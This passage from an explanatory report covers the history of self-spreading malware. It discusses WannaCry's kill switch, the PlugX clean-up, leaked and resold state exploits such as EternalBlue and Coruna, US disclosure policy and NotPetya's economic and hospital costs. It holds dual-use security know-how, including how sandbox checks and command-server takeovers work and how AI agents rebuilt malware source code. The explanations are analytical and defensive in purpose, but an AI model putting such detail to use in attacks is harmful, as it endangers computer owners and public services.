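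Hutchins routinely registered such addresses and had registered several thousand in the past year. Malware often tries to contact command servers whose addresses have lapsed or were never registered. A defender who takes over such an address can turn it into a *sinkhole*, which infected machines contact but attackers can't use to control them. Hutchins wanted to count the victims and warn them.

Hutchins did not know at first that he had stopped the worm. He had sent his copy to an analyst at Talos, who could not get it to do anything. One of Hutchins's employees examined the code and told him that registering the address had set off the encryption. A researcher at the security company Proofpoint said the opposite. To find out, Hutchins ran the malware with the address working, and nothing happened. He then changed a setting on the test computer so that the connection would fail, and WannaCry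 locked the files.

WannaCry made this check when it started. It quit if the address answered, and otherwise encrypted the computer's files and began to spread. Copies that were already running could go on attacking other computers, but each new copy that could reach the address quit at once, so R fell to zero for those copies.

By then the worm had been spreading for five and a half to nine and a half hours, judging by the times in Hutchins's account. SecurityWeek puts the total at more than 200,000 users in over 150 countries, while NetSec.news' *Recent WannaCry Attack on Chip Manufacturer Expected to Cost $170 Million* gives about 300,000 devices. Researchers based such estimates partly on the sinkhole, which recorded computers where WannaCry started after the registration. WannaCry quit on those computers without locking anything, so the sinkhole's count doesn't show how many computers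 lost data.

Administrators usually block any address that malware contacts, but as DomainTools (2017) pointed out, they wanted their computers to reach the kill switch's address. A company that blocked it would have allowed WannaCry to run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped make sure that nobody mistook Hutchins's servers for the criminals'.

### Why WannaCry had the check

The makers may have wanted an emergency stop in case they lost control of the worm. Hutchins thinks they were trying to detect a *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Analysts run malware in sandboxes, some of which answer every request for a web address, even one that does not exist. An answer from an unregistered address would show that the malware was being studied, and it could then quit before analysts learned anything from it.

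Other malware checks for sandboxes more carefully. Necurs looks up five random addresses and quits if they all lead to the same place. The addresses are different each time, so nobody can register them in advance. WannaCry used one fixed address, so registering it made every connected copy behave as if it were in a sandbox.

Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither explanation satisfying. Researchers were widely known to register such addresses, so the makers should have expected somebody to do it quickly. They also had better ways to detect a sandbox or to build an emergency stop that only they could easily use. Grooten also dismisses a rumour that Hutchins had planted the check himself to look like a hero.

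The sandbox explanation seems more likely because it requires only carelessness. If the maker wanted an emergency stop, they chose one that any stranger could trigger by buying a web address. Either way, WannaCry ran unless it received an answer, so it stayed active whenever the connection failed, whereas a worm that needed an answer to continue would have stopped.

### Altered versions and isolated networks

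Hutchins warned the day after the outbreak that somebody could remove the check and try again. On 14 May two altered versions appeared. One checked a different address, which Suiche (2017) registered the same day. The other could spread but could not lock files, because part of it was corrupted. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a third address on 15 May. The company had registered it, and it was receiving about one connection per second. DomainTools wrote two days later that versions with no kill switch were also circulating.

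The security company Sophos found that a computer infected with a broken version was protected from the original. It strongly advised against relying on this, because any computer that caught a broken version lacked Microsoft's fix. Sophos also found that the original kill switch was still preventing a second outbreak, although it no longer made any difference to many victims. Somebody therefore has to keep the kill switch's address registered and working for as long as unpatched computers and copies of the original remain.

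In August 2018, fifteen months after the outbreak, a WannaCry variant stopped production at TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract maker of computer chips. On 3 August, staff installed a new production machine that was already infected. They connected it to the company's private network without first scanning it in isolation, Chen reported in the Taipei Times. The worm spread to machines in other plants. TSMC later acknowledged in its annual report that its firewalls had not effectively contained it.

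Many of the machines ran Windows 7. TSMC could install fixes on them only with the supplier's help and while production was stopped, so it was hard to keep them all up to date. The malware did not encrypt data, but it made machines crash and restart continually. TSMC (2018) reported that about 80% of the affected machines were working again by the afternoon of 5 August, and it expected the rest to follow the next day.

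TSMC first expected to lose 3% of its revenue for the quarter, then lowered the estimate to 2%, or about $170 million. Its annual report lists a loss of about $85 million. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the early estimates included sales that TSMC expected to make up in the following quarter.

Two technology news sites, Notebookcheck and SensorsTechForum, link the outbreak to TSMC's production machines having no direct internet connection, which left the worm unable to reach the kill switch. This is plausible, but the variant may not have had a working switch, since the lack of encryption suggests it was one of the broken versions. If it did have the original check, the isolation meant to protect the factory also blocked the signal that would have stopped the worm. TSMC could have avoided this by having a server on its own network answer for the address, since Hutchins's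 test showed that any successful connection was enough.

After the outbreak, TSMC set up an automatic system to keep unprotected machines off its network and tightened the controls between plants. These measures work against any worm that arrives on a new machine, whether or not it has a kill switch.

### Removing PlugX from strangers' computers

Hutchins stopped WannaCry without changing anything on the victims' computers. Removing installed malware usually means sending a command to infected computers without their owners' consent.

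PlugX is a spying program that groups linked to China have used since at least 2008. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda added the ability to spread by USB stick. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid the group to develop this version. Someone who plugs in an infected stick sees what looks like the drive. When they click on it, their files open as expected, but PlugX installs itself on the computer and then infects other sticks plugged into it. It also copies certain files to a hidden folder on the stick, which can carry them across an air gap.

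The makers later abandoned the command server, but the worm kept spreading and trying to contact it. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), written by the two Sekoia researchers who ran the operation, reports that the address received about 1,000 requests per second. Over six months, they counted requests from more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day.

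The daily figure probably better reflects how many computers were infected at once. Internet providers often give a computer a new address, so one computer can appear many times in a six-month total. Several computers in an office can also share one address, which makes the daily figure too low. Aimé and Meslay called the infected computers "essentially a small botnet" (a group of computers under common control), while Sekoia later spoke of several million victims.

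Anyone who controlled that address could send commands to all these computers. PlugX encrypted its messages, but half of the key was in the malware and the server supplied the other half. The malware could not check that the server belonged to its makers. This weakness made a rescue possible, but a criminal could have bought the address for $7 and exploited it too. If the makers had required every command to be signed with a secret key, neither Sekoia nor a criminal could have given the worm commands.

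Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to remove PlugX. The first used its built-in command to delete itself, which a single reply from the server could trigger. This cleaned the computer but left any USB stick infected. The second took six replies and sent a small program that cleaned the computer and any infected stick plugged in at the time. The program also moved the owner's files back to where they belonged and deleted the copies PlugX had collected. The researchers considered this second method very intrusive.

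Sekoia was worried about the legal problems, so it let each country's authorities decide whether to use either method, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. An internet address does not reliably show which country a computer is in, because the computer may connect through a provider in another country. Each government therefore had to list the networks it allowed Sekoia to clean, and Sekoia's server sent the removal command only to computers that connected from those networks.

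French authorities started the operation on 18 July 2024, with Europol's help. About a hundred victims in France and five other European countries benefited first, according to The Hacker News (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for Sekoia's records of infected networks and 22 were interested in removal, but only ten went through with it. They mostly chose the simpler method. In all, Sekoia sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 internet addresses, or almost eleven per address, perhaps because many computers shared an address or because infected USB sticks kept bringing the worm back.

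In the United States, the FBI obtained nine court warrants between August 2024 and the end of the operation on 3 January 2025, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. It first tested the removal commands and found that they did not affect a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. Most owners were unaware of the infection, and the FBI arranged for their internet providers to notify them.

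The case for acting without the owners' consent is strong here, because they did not know about the infection and anyone who obtained the address could have exploited it. But a mistake in a removal command would affect thousands of computers at once, and the owners would have no chance to object. Warrants and testing the command first reduce this risk, though a test cannot include every kind of computer the command might reach.

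The French and American totals together come to only about a tenth of the addresses Sekoia saw on a typical day, even if they do not overlap. Sekoia was not surprised, because the countries that asked for removal were not the most infected, and some listed only a few networks. The decision to respect each country's authority therefore left most of the infected computers untouched. Sekoia had also taken over only one of the four command servers it knew of.

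### Worms that look up new command servers

Sekoia could take over this version of PlugX because it relied on a fixed address. Gamaredon, a group that Ukraine's security service ties to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), makes worms that are harder to take over. Its LitterDrifter worm, which Check Point Research analysed in 2023, spread by USB stick and used a broad and changing set of command servers.

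GammaWorm, which Sekoia described in 2026, copies itself to USB sticks and network drives. It hides the real folders and replaces them with malicious shortcuts whose provocative Ukrainian names tempt people to click. It reads the current addresses of its command servers from public services such as Telegram and Cloudflare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FSB Group Gamaredon Hides Worm in Windows Data Streams*. If defenders seize a server, the operators can post a new address, and infected computers will find it the next time they check.

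Defenders could ask Telegram to remove the post, but the operators can publish another. Defenders could also block these services, but many people in Ukraine need them for ordinary purposes. The French security company HarfangLab found that another Gamaredon program, PteroLNK, also stores a backup address on the infected computer. Removing the public post therefore might not cut the program off from its operators.

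This also makes it harder to clean a single computer. If an administrator misses one component, it can fetch the others again, so Sekoia advises wiping the machine completely. But a wiped computer can catch the worm again from a USB stick. It is unclear how GammaWorm first gets into an organisation. The Hacker News (2026) reports Sekoia's view that either another Gamaredon program installs it or somebody plugs in an infected stick.

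### How long a clean-up lasts

Retadup, a criminal worm, spread widely by USB stick in 2017. In 2019 French police took control of its command servers and ordered the infected computers to delete it. This removed it from more than 850,000 devices, far more than the PlugX operation reached.

The order missed USB sticks and computers without internet access, as CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026) explains. The registrations of the old command addresses must later have lapsed, because somebody began registering them again in 2024. Surviving copies of the worm still contacted these addresses, and the new owner used those copies to install other malware. It is unknown whether the new owner was the worm's author, according to The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026).

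Kaspersky reported the revival in November 2026. Its products had blocked about 15,000 infection attempts between January and September, many of them in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia. This is under 2% of the number cleaned in 2019, but the two figures are hard to compare because Kaspersky sees only its own customers and counted attacks that failed.

A single clean-up may not last. In the growth model from earlier, it reduces the number of infected computers but does not change β or N, because a cleaned computer can catch the worm again. In the example with 100,000 vulnerable machines and β at 0.1 per day, if half are infected and the authorities clean 98% of those, the remaining 1,000 infections grow back to 50,000 in about 46 days. Retadup seems to have recovered much more slowly, perhaps because Windows and antivirus programs had improved in the meantime.

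The police could not have found every USB stick, but somebody could have kept the addresses registered. The surviving copies would still have spread from stick to computer, but nobody could have used those addresses to give them new instructions.

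## How state tools are stolen, captured and reused

Retadup's new owner got working malware by registering a few lapsed addresses. State tools, however, mostly reach new users when somebody steals them from the agency or company that holds them, a victim records them during an attack, or an outsider takes apart a copy left on an infected computer. A thief may get everything, including the software for operating the tools, while a victim gets only what the attacker sent.

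### Why the fix for EternalBlue did not end the danger

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that they said came from the Equation Group, the name security companies use for the NSA's hackers. They released samples and offered the full collection to the highest bidder, according to Symantec's *Buckeye*. They published more over the following months, ending with a large batch on 14 April 2017 (CERT-EU, 2019). Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools.

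The last batch contained EternalBlue and EternalRomance, the two exploits that NotPetya later used. It also contained DoublePulsar, a backdoor for installing further malware, and FuzzBunch, a program for managing the other tools. People who downloaded the batch could use the exploits without first working out how they worked.

Microsoft had already released a fix in March. Someone had probably warned it, most likely the NSA, which had good reason to do so once it feared that the Shadow Brokers had these exploits. Even so, the fix came seven months after the group's first release. The NSA may not have known at first which tools it had lost.

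WannaCry broke out on 12 May, four weeks after the publication and at least six weeks after the fix. NotPetya followed on 27 June. A WannaCry variant stopped TSMC's factories in August 2018, almost a year and a half after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

The publication gave everybody the exploit on a single day, but owners had to install the fix one computer at a time. In March, a computer without the update was at risk only from the few people who already had the exploit. By mid-May, the same computer was exposed to a worm that tried random addresses across the internet.

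### What Buckeye may have captured

At least one other group had some of these tools before the leak. Buckeye, a China-linked espionage group also known as APT3, used a variant of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, over a year before the Shadow Brokers published their version. An hour later, Buckeye attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

Buckeye installed DoublePulsar with its own exploit program, which combined two Windows flaws that were zero-days at the time. One was the flaw behind EternalRomance, which Buckeye was using almost a year before Microsoft fixed it and 15 months before NotPetya. Symantec reported the other flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2019.

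Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it had recorded, possibly while the Equation Group was attacking it. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar supported newer versions of Windows than the leaked version and had an extra layer of disguise, so it probably did not come from the collection the Shadow Brokers had. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only a few of the tools. It learned how a victim's memory was laid out through a second flaw that the NSA's exploits did not use, as one would expect of a group that had recovered part of a method and had to supply the rest.

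Symantec considers two other explanations less well supported. Buckeye might have broken into a poorly secured Equation Group server, or an insider might have passed it the tools. The server explanation is hard to dismiss, because a machine set up for one attack could easily have held a recent version of DoublePulsar without the management software, so the evidence favours capture only modestly.

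Symantec was less careful when it announced the finding. Its press release, *Buckeye attack group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers leak*, presents the case as the first the company had seen of a group recovering tools used against it and using them to attack others. Eric Chien, a director at Symantec, told CBS News much the same. CERT-EU was more cautious, writing that nobody knows how Buckeye obtained the tool.

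Buckeye's tools also stayed in use after the group seemed to stop work in mid-2017. The United States indicted three alleged members that November, but somebody went on using the group's exploit program, alongside different malware, until at least September 2018, and compiled a new version in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft had fixed the second flaw. Buckeye may have handed the program to another group, or replaced its other tools and carried on.

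If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, a state risks giving away an exploit every time it uses one against a capable opponent. Gauss's makers could encrypt their payload so that it opened only on the target, but encryption protects an exploit much less well, because the vulnerable program has to receive the exploit in a form that works. An opponent that records the traffic can then study it indefinitely.

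### The exploits an executive sold

Peter Williams stole eight exploit components over three years from the American defence contractor where he was general manager and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The contractor was supposed to sell this software only to the US government and selected allies. The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker* identifies the business as Trenchant, a division of L3Harris.

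Williams's contracts with the broker promised him further payments for supporting the tools after the sale. This arrangement made the theft more useful to the buyer than a single leak, because exploits stop working as software changes unless somebody adapts them. Prosecutors put the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and Williams admitted he had cost his employer $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

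The Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) names the broker as Matrix LLC, also known as Operation Zero, and describes the eight items as zero-day exploits. The US Treasury, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, says Operation Zero resold them to at least one unauthorised user. Neither statement identifies the exploits or the buyer. The prosecutor said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but this describes potential access, and no count of actual victims is public.

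The Shadow Brokers at least announced publicly what they had. A private sale gives users no such warning, and the software maker may not learn of the flaw unless the tool's original owner chooses to report it.

### An iPhone kit with three successive users

Coruna is a collection of 23 iPhone exploits that can take over a vulnerable phone when its owner opens a web page. It works on versions of Apple's iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows it through three users during 2025.

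| When in 2025 | User | Who received the exploits |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | Highly selected targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users in one area who visited compromised Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | iPhone users anywhere who visited fake finance websites |

The last group used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency and no longer selected visitors by location. Earlier groups had chosen their targets selectively, but the exploits didn't require later users to do the same. A target check that depends on the operator is lost as soon as someone else uses the tool. Stuxnet's makers put their check inside the payload, where a new user would at least have had to find and remove it.

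In 2023 Kaspersky investigated an attack on iPhones connected to its own office Wi-Fi, which it named Operation Triangulation, and reported the flaws to Apple. Kaspersky's *Coruna* shows that the kit contained an updated version of an exploit from that attack. Four other exploits for the core of the operating system shared the same code base, and two of them date from after Kaspersky discovered the operation. This suggests that the original developers, or somebody who had their source code, wrote the exploits. A victim working from captured traffic is unlikely to have produced such a consistent set.

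Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is unclear how the kit changed hands, but sees signs of a market in second-hand exploits. Jacobs reports in *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data* that Rocky Cole, a former NSA employee who co-founded the security company iVerify, thinks Coruna was very likely built for an American customer or sold to one. Google noted that the comments in the code were in native English, but neither Google nor Kaspersky names a maker. Google, Kaspersky and the Justice Department don't connect the kit with Williams, although the dates suggest a possible link.

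Coruna does not work on the latest version of iOS, and Apple had fixed the best-known flaws it exploits by early 2024. Like EternalBlue, it remained worth using because many people had not updated. In November 2026, *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) described an operation that delivered exploits from Coruna and a similar kit through online advertisements. Roshan and Stein had linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation in about six months, and it had targeted people in over 47 countries.

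### What Iran learned from being attacked

A victim can also learn from an attack without reusing any of its code. The usual example begins in April 2012, when a wiper, a program that destroys data, hit Iran's oil industry. Four months later, another wiper, Shamoon, destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. American officials blame Iran for the Shamoon attack.

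In an April 2013 briefing, which The Intercept published in 2015, the NSA linked the Aramco attack to the earlier attack on Iran's oil industry. The agency described the Aramco attack as the first of its kind it had seen from Iran and concluded that Iran had shown it could learn from what others did.

This is good evidence of what the NSA believed, but weaker evidence of what Iran learned from the attack. Kaspersky's researchers judged in 2012 that Shamoon was probably an imitation of the earlier wiper, not the same program. Software that deletes files is also relatively easy to write, and Iran could have thought of using it without being attacked first. Iran may have learned mainly that a wiper was an acceptable way to hit an oil company, or it may simply have wanted to retaliate, and the order of events fits both explanations.

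WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) reports that the journalist Kim Zetter warned Congress in 2025 that others could use Stuxnet's techniques against American infrastructure, for example to make trains collide or cut off a hospital's electricity. Stuxnet's code was of little use against anything but centrifuges like those at Natanz, but the idea of altering a machine while its operators see normal readings applies to many kinds of plant. An attacker would still need detailed knowledge of the target plant, which published analyses of Stuxnet do not supply.

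### Source code rebuilt from samples

In September 2026 an unknown researcher published what was presented as reconstructed source code for Stuxnet. Programmers write and edit software as source code, but the recovered Stuxnet samples contain only the machine instructions made from it. According to *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026), the researcher seems to have combined work by AI with existing public decompilations, which are rough translations of the samples back into source code. Nobody had verified or tested the result, and some programmers dismissed it as "AI slop".

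Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code, publishes it on Github* took the code more at face value and noted that it came with build instructions. Even if that is right, the code is mostly of historical interest. It needs Windows XP or Windows 7, and the full payload needs Siemens software and ideally the industrial equipment too. Microsoft fixed the flaws long ago, and a faithful copy would be well past its built-in expiry date. Someone able to remove these limits and find new flaws to exploit would gain little from the old code.

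Researchers at the security company Intezer ran a more careful experiment that autumn, which is better evidence of where this is heading. They had AI agents (language models that run commands and use tools) rebuild source code for TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Talos attributes to the espionage group Turla. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines, according to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026). The researchers compiled this code and compared it with the original using a standard tool, which matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar.

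That score measures how the programs are built, so Intezer also compared what their functions do. Intezer did not publish how long the work took or what it cost. Comparing functions would be harder with Stuxnet, because part of the worm runs on Siemens controllers and its effects depend on the motors attached to them.

People who capture a sample have always been able to run it again, but changing what it does took rare skill. If AI agents can turn samples into code that a programmer can edit, many more people could remove a target check or a kill switch. Defenders gain too, as the work on fast16 showed. Intezer suggests that software makers scramble their programs to make them harder for agents to read, and makers of malware can do the same.

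### The argument over keeping flaws secret

An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it or have it fixed, but it can't fix the flaw only for its own side. The hospitals, banks and ministries it protects use the same Windows as the people it spies on. Disclosing a flaw helps all of them, but once the agency's targets install the fix, it can no longer use the flaw to spy on them.

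Supporters of keeping some flaws secret say they provide intelligence an agency could not easily get otherwise. They add that if rivals seldom find the same flaws, disclosure ends the agency's access while protecting the public from an unlikely attack. Critics reply that the agency takes this risk on behalf of people who don't know about it. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) drew a similar lesson from Buckeye, that once one outsider has copied a tool or used the same flaw, others can follow.

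The United States settles such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it set up in 2010. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains the steps in the original charter:

1. An agency that discovers a zero-day describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
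3. If they disagree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA and the departments of State, Justice and Homeland Security.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.
5. If the government learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting a withheld flaw, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it after all.

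A revised charter in 2017 gave priority to the public's interest unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But an agency can skip the review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under certain agreements. Sellers ask for non-disclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws that outsiders are especially likely to have. Most of the process is also policy, not law, so a president can change it. During the process's first three years, the agencies did not follow it, and the NSA reviewed its flaws by itself.

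Few figures are public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. It does not give the number withheld. The intelligence agencies also do not record how many of the 39 flaws were later fixed, although EternalBlue had shown how much depends on what happens after disclosure.

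The government has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. At that rate, 29 new disclosures would mean that the board withheld about three new flaws in 2023. The ten flaws it released from earlier years would then equal more than three years' worth of withheld flaws. The board may have released an unusually large number of old flaws that year, or it may have previously reviewed more flaws or withheld a larger share of them. The published figures don't show which.

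Katie Moussouris, who advised the government and previously worked on security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge the risk properly. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft finds it hard to know how many medical devices or bank machines contain a given piece of its code.

### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies published in 2017 provide the best-known evidence on rediscovery. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that flaws from a private seller generally lasted about seven years before somebody disclosed them or a new version of the software happened to remove them. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who used public records of flaws in browsers and phone software, put the rate at 15 to 20%.

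These rates sound low for a single flaw, but they add up. If others find each flaw independently with probability r per year, the chance that they find at least one of n flaws within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(nt)

For one flaw held for seven years, P is about 34% at RAND's rate and 68% at a rate of 15%. For ten flaws held for one year, P is about 44% at RAND's rate and 80% at 15%. An agency can therefore be right that each flaw will probably stay secret this year and still expect to lose some of them.

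Both studies also rely on reported discoveries, so they would miss an opponent who finds a flaw and quietly exploits it. Buckeye's own zero-day, for example, went unreported for two and a half years after its first known use.

WannaCry's makers got EternalBlue from the Shadow Brokers, along with the rest of the batch, rather than by rediscovering the flaw. An agency usually loses flaws to rediscovery one at a time, but a theft can expose a whole collection at once, however obscure each flaw was. Any estimate of the risk of keeping a flaw therefore has to include theft and capture. Nobody has published a rate for either; the known cases are too few to calculate one, and an agency that loses a tool has little reason to announce it.

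The rediscovery figures are also out of date, because both studies came before AI could search for flaws on its own. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reports that AI has sped up both finding and exploiting flaws. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes such capabilities in both the United States and China, and the risk from old systems that no longer receive fixes. Two teams that run similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, which would raise r. An agency would then have less time to use a secret flaw, so the flaw would be less useful to it, and the case for disclosing flaws in common software would be stronger than in 2017. But system owners would still have to install the fixes, and faster discovery gives them less time to do so.

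## What bystanders lost, and who was held responsible

The companies that NotPetya hit had no say in the NSA's decision to keep EternalBlue secret or in the attackers' decision to release the worm. They paid for the damage anyway, and so did many firms that merely bought from them.

### How the losses reached other companies

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) measured these costs in *Pirates without Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They searched company filings and about 4,500 newspaper articles for victims, and found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia whose suppliers and customers they could identify. Together, the eight companies reported costs of about $1.8 billion.

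| Company | Reported cost | What the attack disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Drug and vaccine production, research and sales |
| FedEx | $400 million | Deliveries by its European business, TNT Express |
| Maersk | $300 million | Shipping and port terminals |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Food distribution |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing of consumer goods |
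| Nuance | $92 million | Dictation and transcription for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Email, and some sales |
| WPP | $15 million | Advertising; its separate systems limited the damage |

The economists then used a database of almost a million business relationships to find 233 customers of these companies. They compared each customer with firms of similar size in the same country and industry that bought from somebody else. In their example, two American makers of medical equipment are alike except that one ships its goods with Maersk and the other with Evergreen, a rival that escaped the worm. In simplified form, they estimated

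β = (change in affected customers' profitability) − (change in similar firms' profitability)

Profitability here means operating profit divided by assets, and the change is from 2014–16 to 2017–18. Subtracting the second term removes changes that affected the whole industry in those years.

Customers of the eight affected companies lost an estimated 1.3 percentage points of profitability, about a quarter of the median firm's profitability. Customers with one to four suppliers in the affected company's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with at least five could easily buy elsewhere and had no measurable loss. The study found no significant losses among the eight companies' own suppliers or among their customers' customers.

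Crosignani and colleagues conclude that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost. The calculation behind this figure, which they call conservative, is questionable. Their published averages give almost exactly $7.3 billion if one takes 1.3% of the customers' yearly *profits*, but the fall they measured was 1.3% of *assets*, which for the same customers would be nearly $120 billion a year. That seems far too high, because a few giant companies own most of those assets and the average effect may not apply to them. The finding that customers with few alternatives suffered most is therefore much better supported than the fourfold estimate.

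The customers coped by spending their cash reserves and drawing on bank credit, for which the banks charged them more. They did not cut jobs or investment more than similar firms did. Within six months they had taken on 13–15% more new suppliers than those firms, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the published version of the study, adds that the new suppliers tended to have better cybersecurity.

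None of this covers Ukraine, where most of the infected computers were, or hospitals, government agencies and unlisted companies anywhere.

### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

The $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's total cost, which most accounts credit to the White House, appeared in an August 2018 Wired article by Andy Greenberg. He described it as a White House assessment and wrote that Tom Bossert, the president's former homeland security adviser, had confirmed it to him. In its public statement that February, the White House had referred only to "billions of dollars in damage". Nobody has published the calculation behind the $10 billion figure.

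*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects 93 loss estimates for 24 major cyberattacks and judges $10 billion the most credible for NotPetya. Johansmeyer takes some confidence from the fact that all the NotPetya estimates he kept lie between $8 billion and $10 billion. However, the $8 billion estimate was his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. He also excluded as outliers both ends of the $3 billion to $57 billion range in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021), which used a theoretical model of how losses spread between organisations that depend on one another.

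Counts of known losses are lower than $10 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations reported an early count of $1.2 billion, and Insurance Times reported that the risk-modelling company RMS put the economic loss at $2.5–3 billion. In a March 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer added up the losses he could trace and got about $4.9 billion. He assumed that victims who published no figure had lost little, because large listed companies have to disclose serious losses. If so, the total should be closer to $5 billion than $10 billion, but his article still uses the higher figure.

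His assumption is probably wrong for Ukraine, to which he assigns at most $560 million. A small business in Kharkiv that lost its accounts did not have to report the loss to a stock exchange. Even for large companies, the figures varied. Verisk, an insurance data company, put FedEx's loss at about $1 billion, while FedEx first disclosed $300 million. Merck reported $670 million for 2017 but claimed more than twice that from its insurers.

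Good evidence supports a loss of several billion dollars. The $10 billion figure is an official's unexplained estimate, and it could be too high or too low. Nobody outside the government knows whether the estimate includes losses like those of Maersk's customers.

### WannaCry in English hospitals

Money is a poor measure of the disruption in hospitals. Hutchins stopped WannaCry on its first day by registering a web address, but by then it had reached much of England's National Health Service (NHS). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) counted 34 infected hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. Another 46 were not infected but were disrupted because they had shut systems down as a precaution or shared them with an infected trust.

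The researchers used daily hospital records from April to June 2017 to compare infected with uninfected trusts during the week of the attack, allowing for the day of the week, public holidays and the usual differences between hospitals. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients. Planned admissions fell by 9% and emergency admissions by 4%, a total of roughly 3,300 people. About 3,800 fewer patients came to their emergency departments, and the trusts cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments.

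Hospital activity across England did not fall noticeably, so other hospitals seem to have taken many of the emergency patients. Five hospitals, including one of London's main trauma centres, had to divert ambulances. The system coped with 34 infected trusts, but Ghafur and colleagues say nobody knows how it would have coped with many more.

The lost work was worth an estimated £5.9 million at the standard prices the NHS pays for each kind of treatment. Lost admissions accounted for £4 million of this, cancelled appointments for £1.3 million and missed emergency visits for £0.6 million.

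The study detected no rise in deaths, but it counted only deaths in emergency departments. A trust averaged about 0.3 of these per day, so the infected trusts would normally have had around 70 in a week. The margin of error was about 0.1 deaths per trust per day, so the study could have missed about 20 extra deaths.

The count would also have missed or misattributed many deaths because of where or when they happened. Hospitals cancelled at least 139 urgent appointments for patients who might have had cancer. If a delay let a tumour spread, the patient may have died years later, and nobody would have connected the death with the worm. A patient who died on a ward would not appear in the count. One who died in another hospital's emergency department after a longer ambulance journey would have been counted as a death at an uninfected trust. The count also excluded complications and the extra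 time people waited in pain.

The Department of Health and Social Care estimated that WannaCry cost about £92 million, nearly 16 times the £5.9 million estimated by Ghafur and colleagues. Most of the difference is £73 million for restoring data and systems after the attack, which the researchers did not try to count. The department's other £19 million is for lost output, and assumes that WannaCry disrupted 1% of all NHS care, including family doctors. Ghafur and colleagues measured actual changes, but only in hospitals. Their figure is the better one for lost hospital work but is clearly too low for the whole cost, since one trust, Barts Health, put its own losses and recovery costs at £4.8 million.

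NotPetya affected patients too. In a 2018 briefing published by the American Presidency Project, an official said several American hospitals could not create electronic records for more than a week. Merck had to borrow doses of its HPV vaccine from the US government's emergency stockpile.

### German wind turbines and a satellite network

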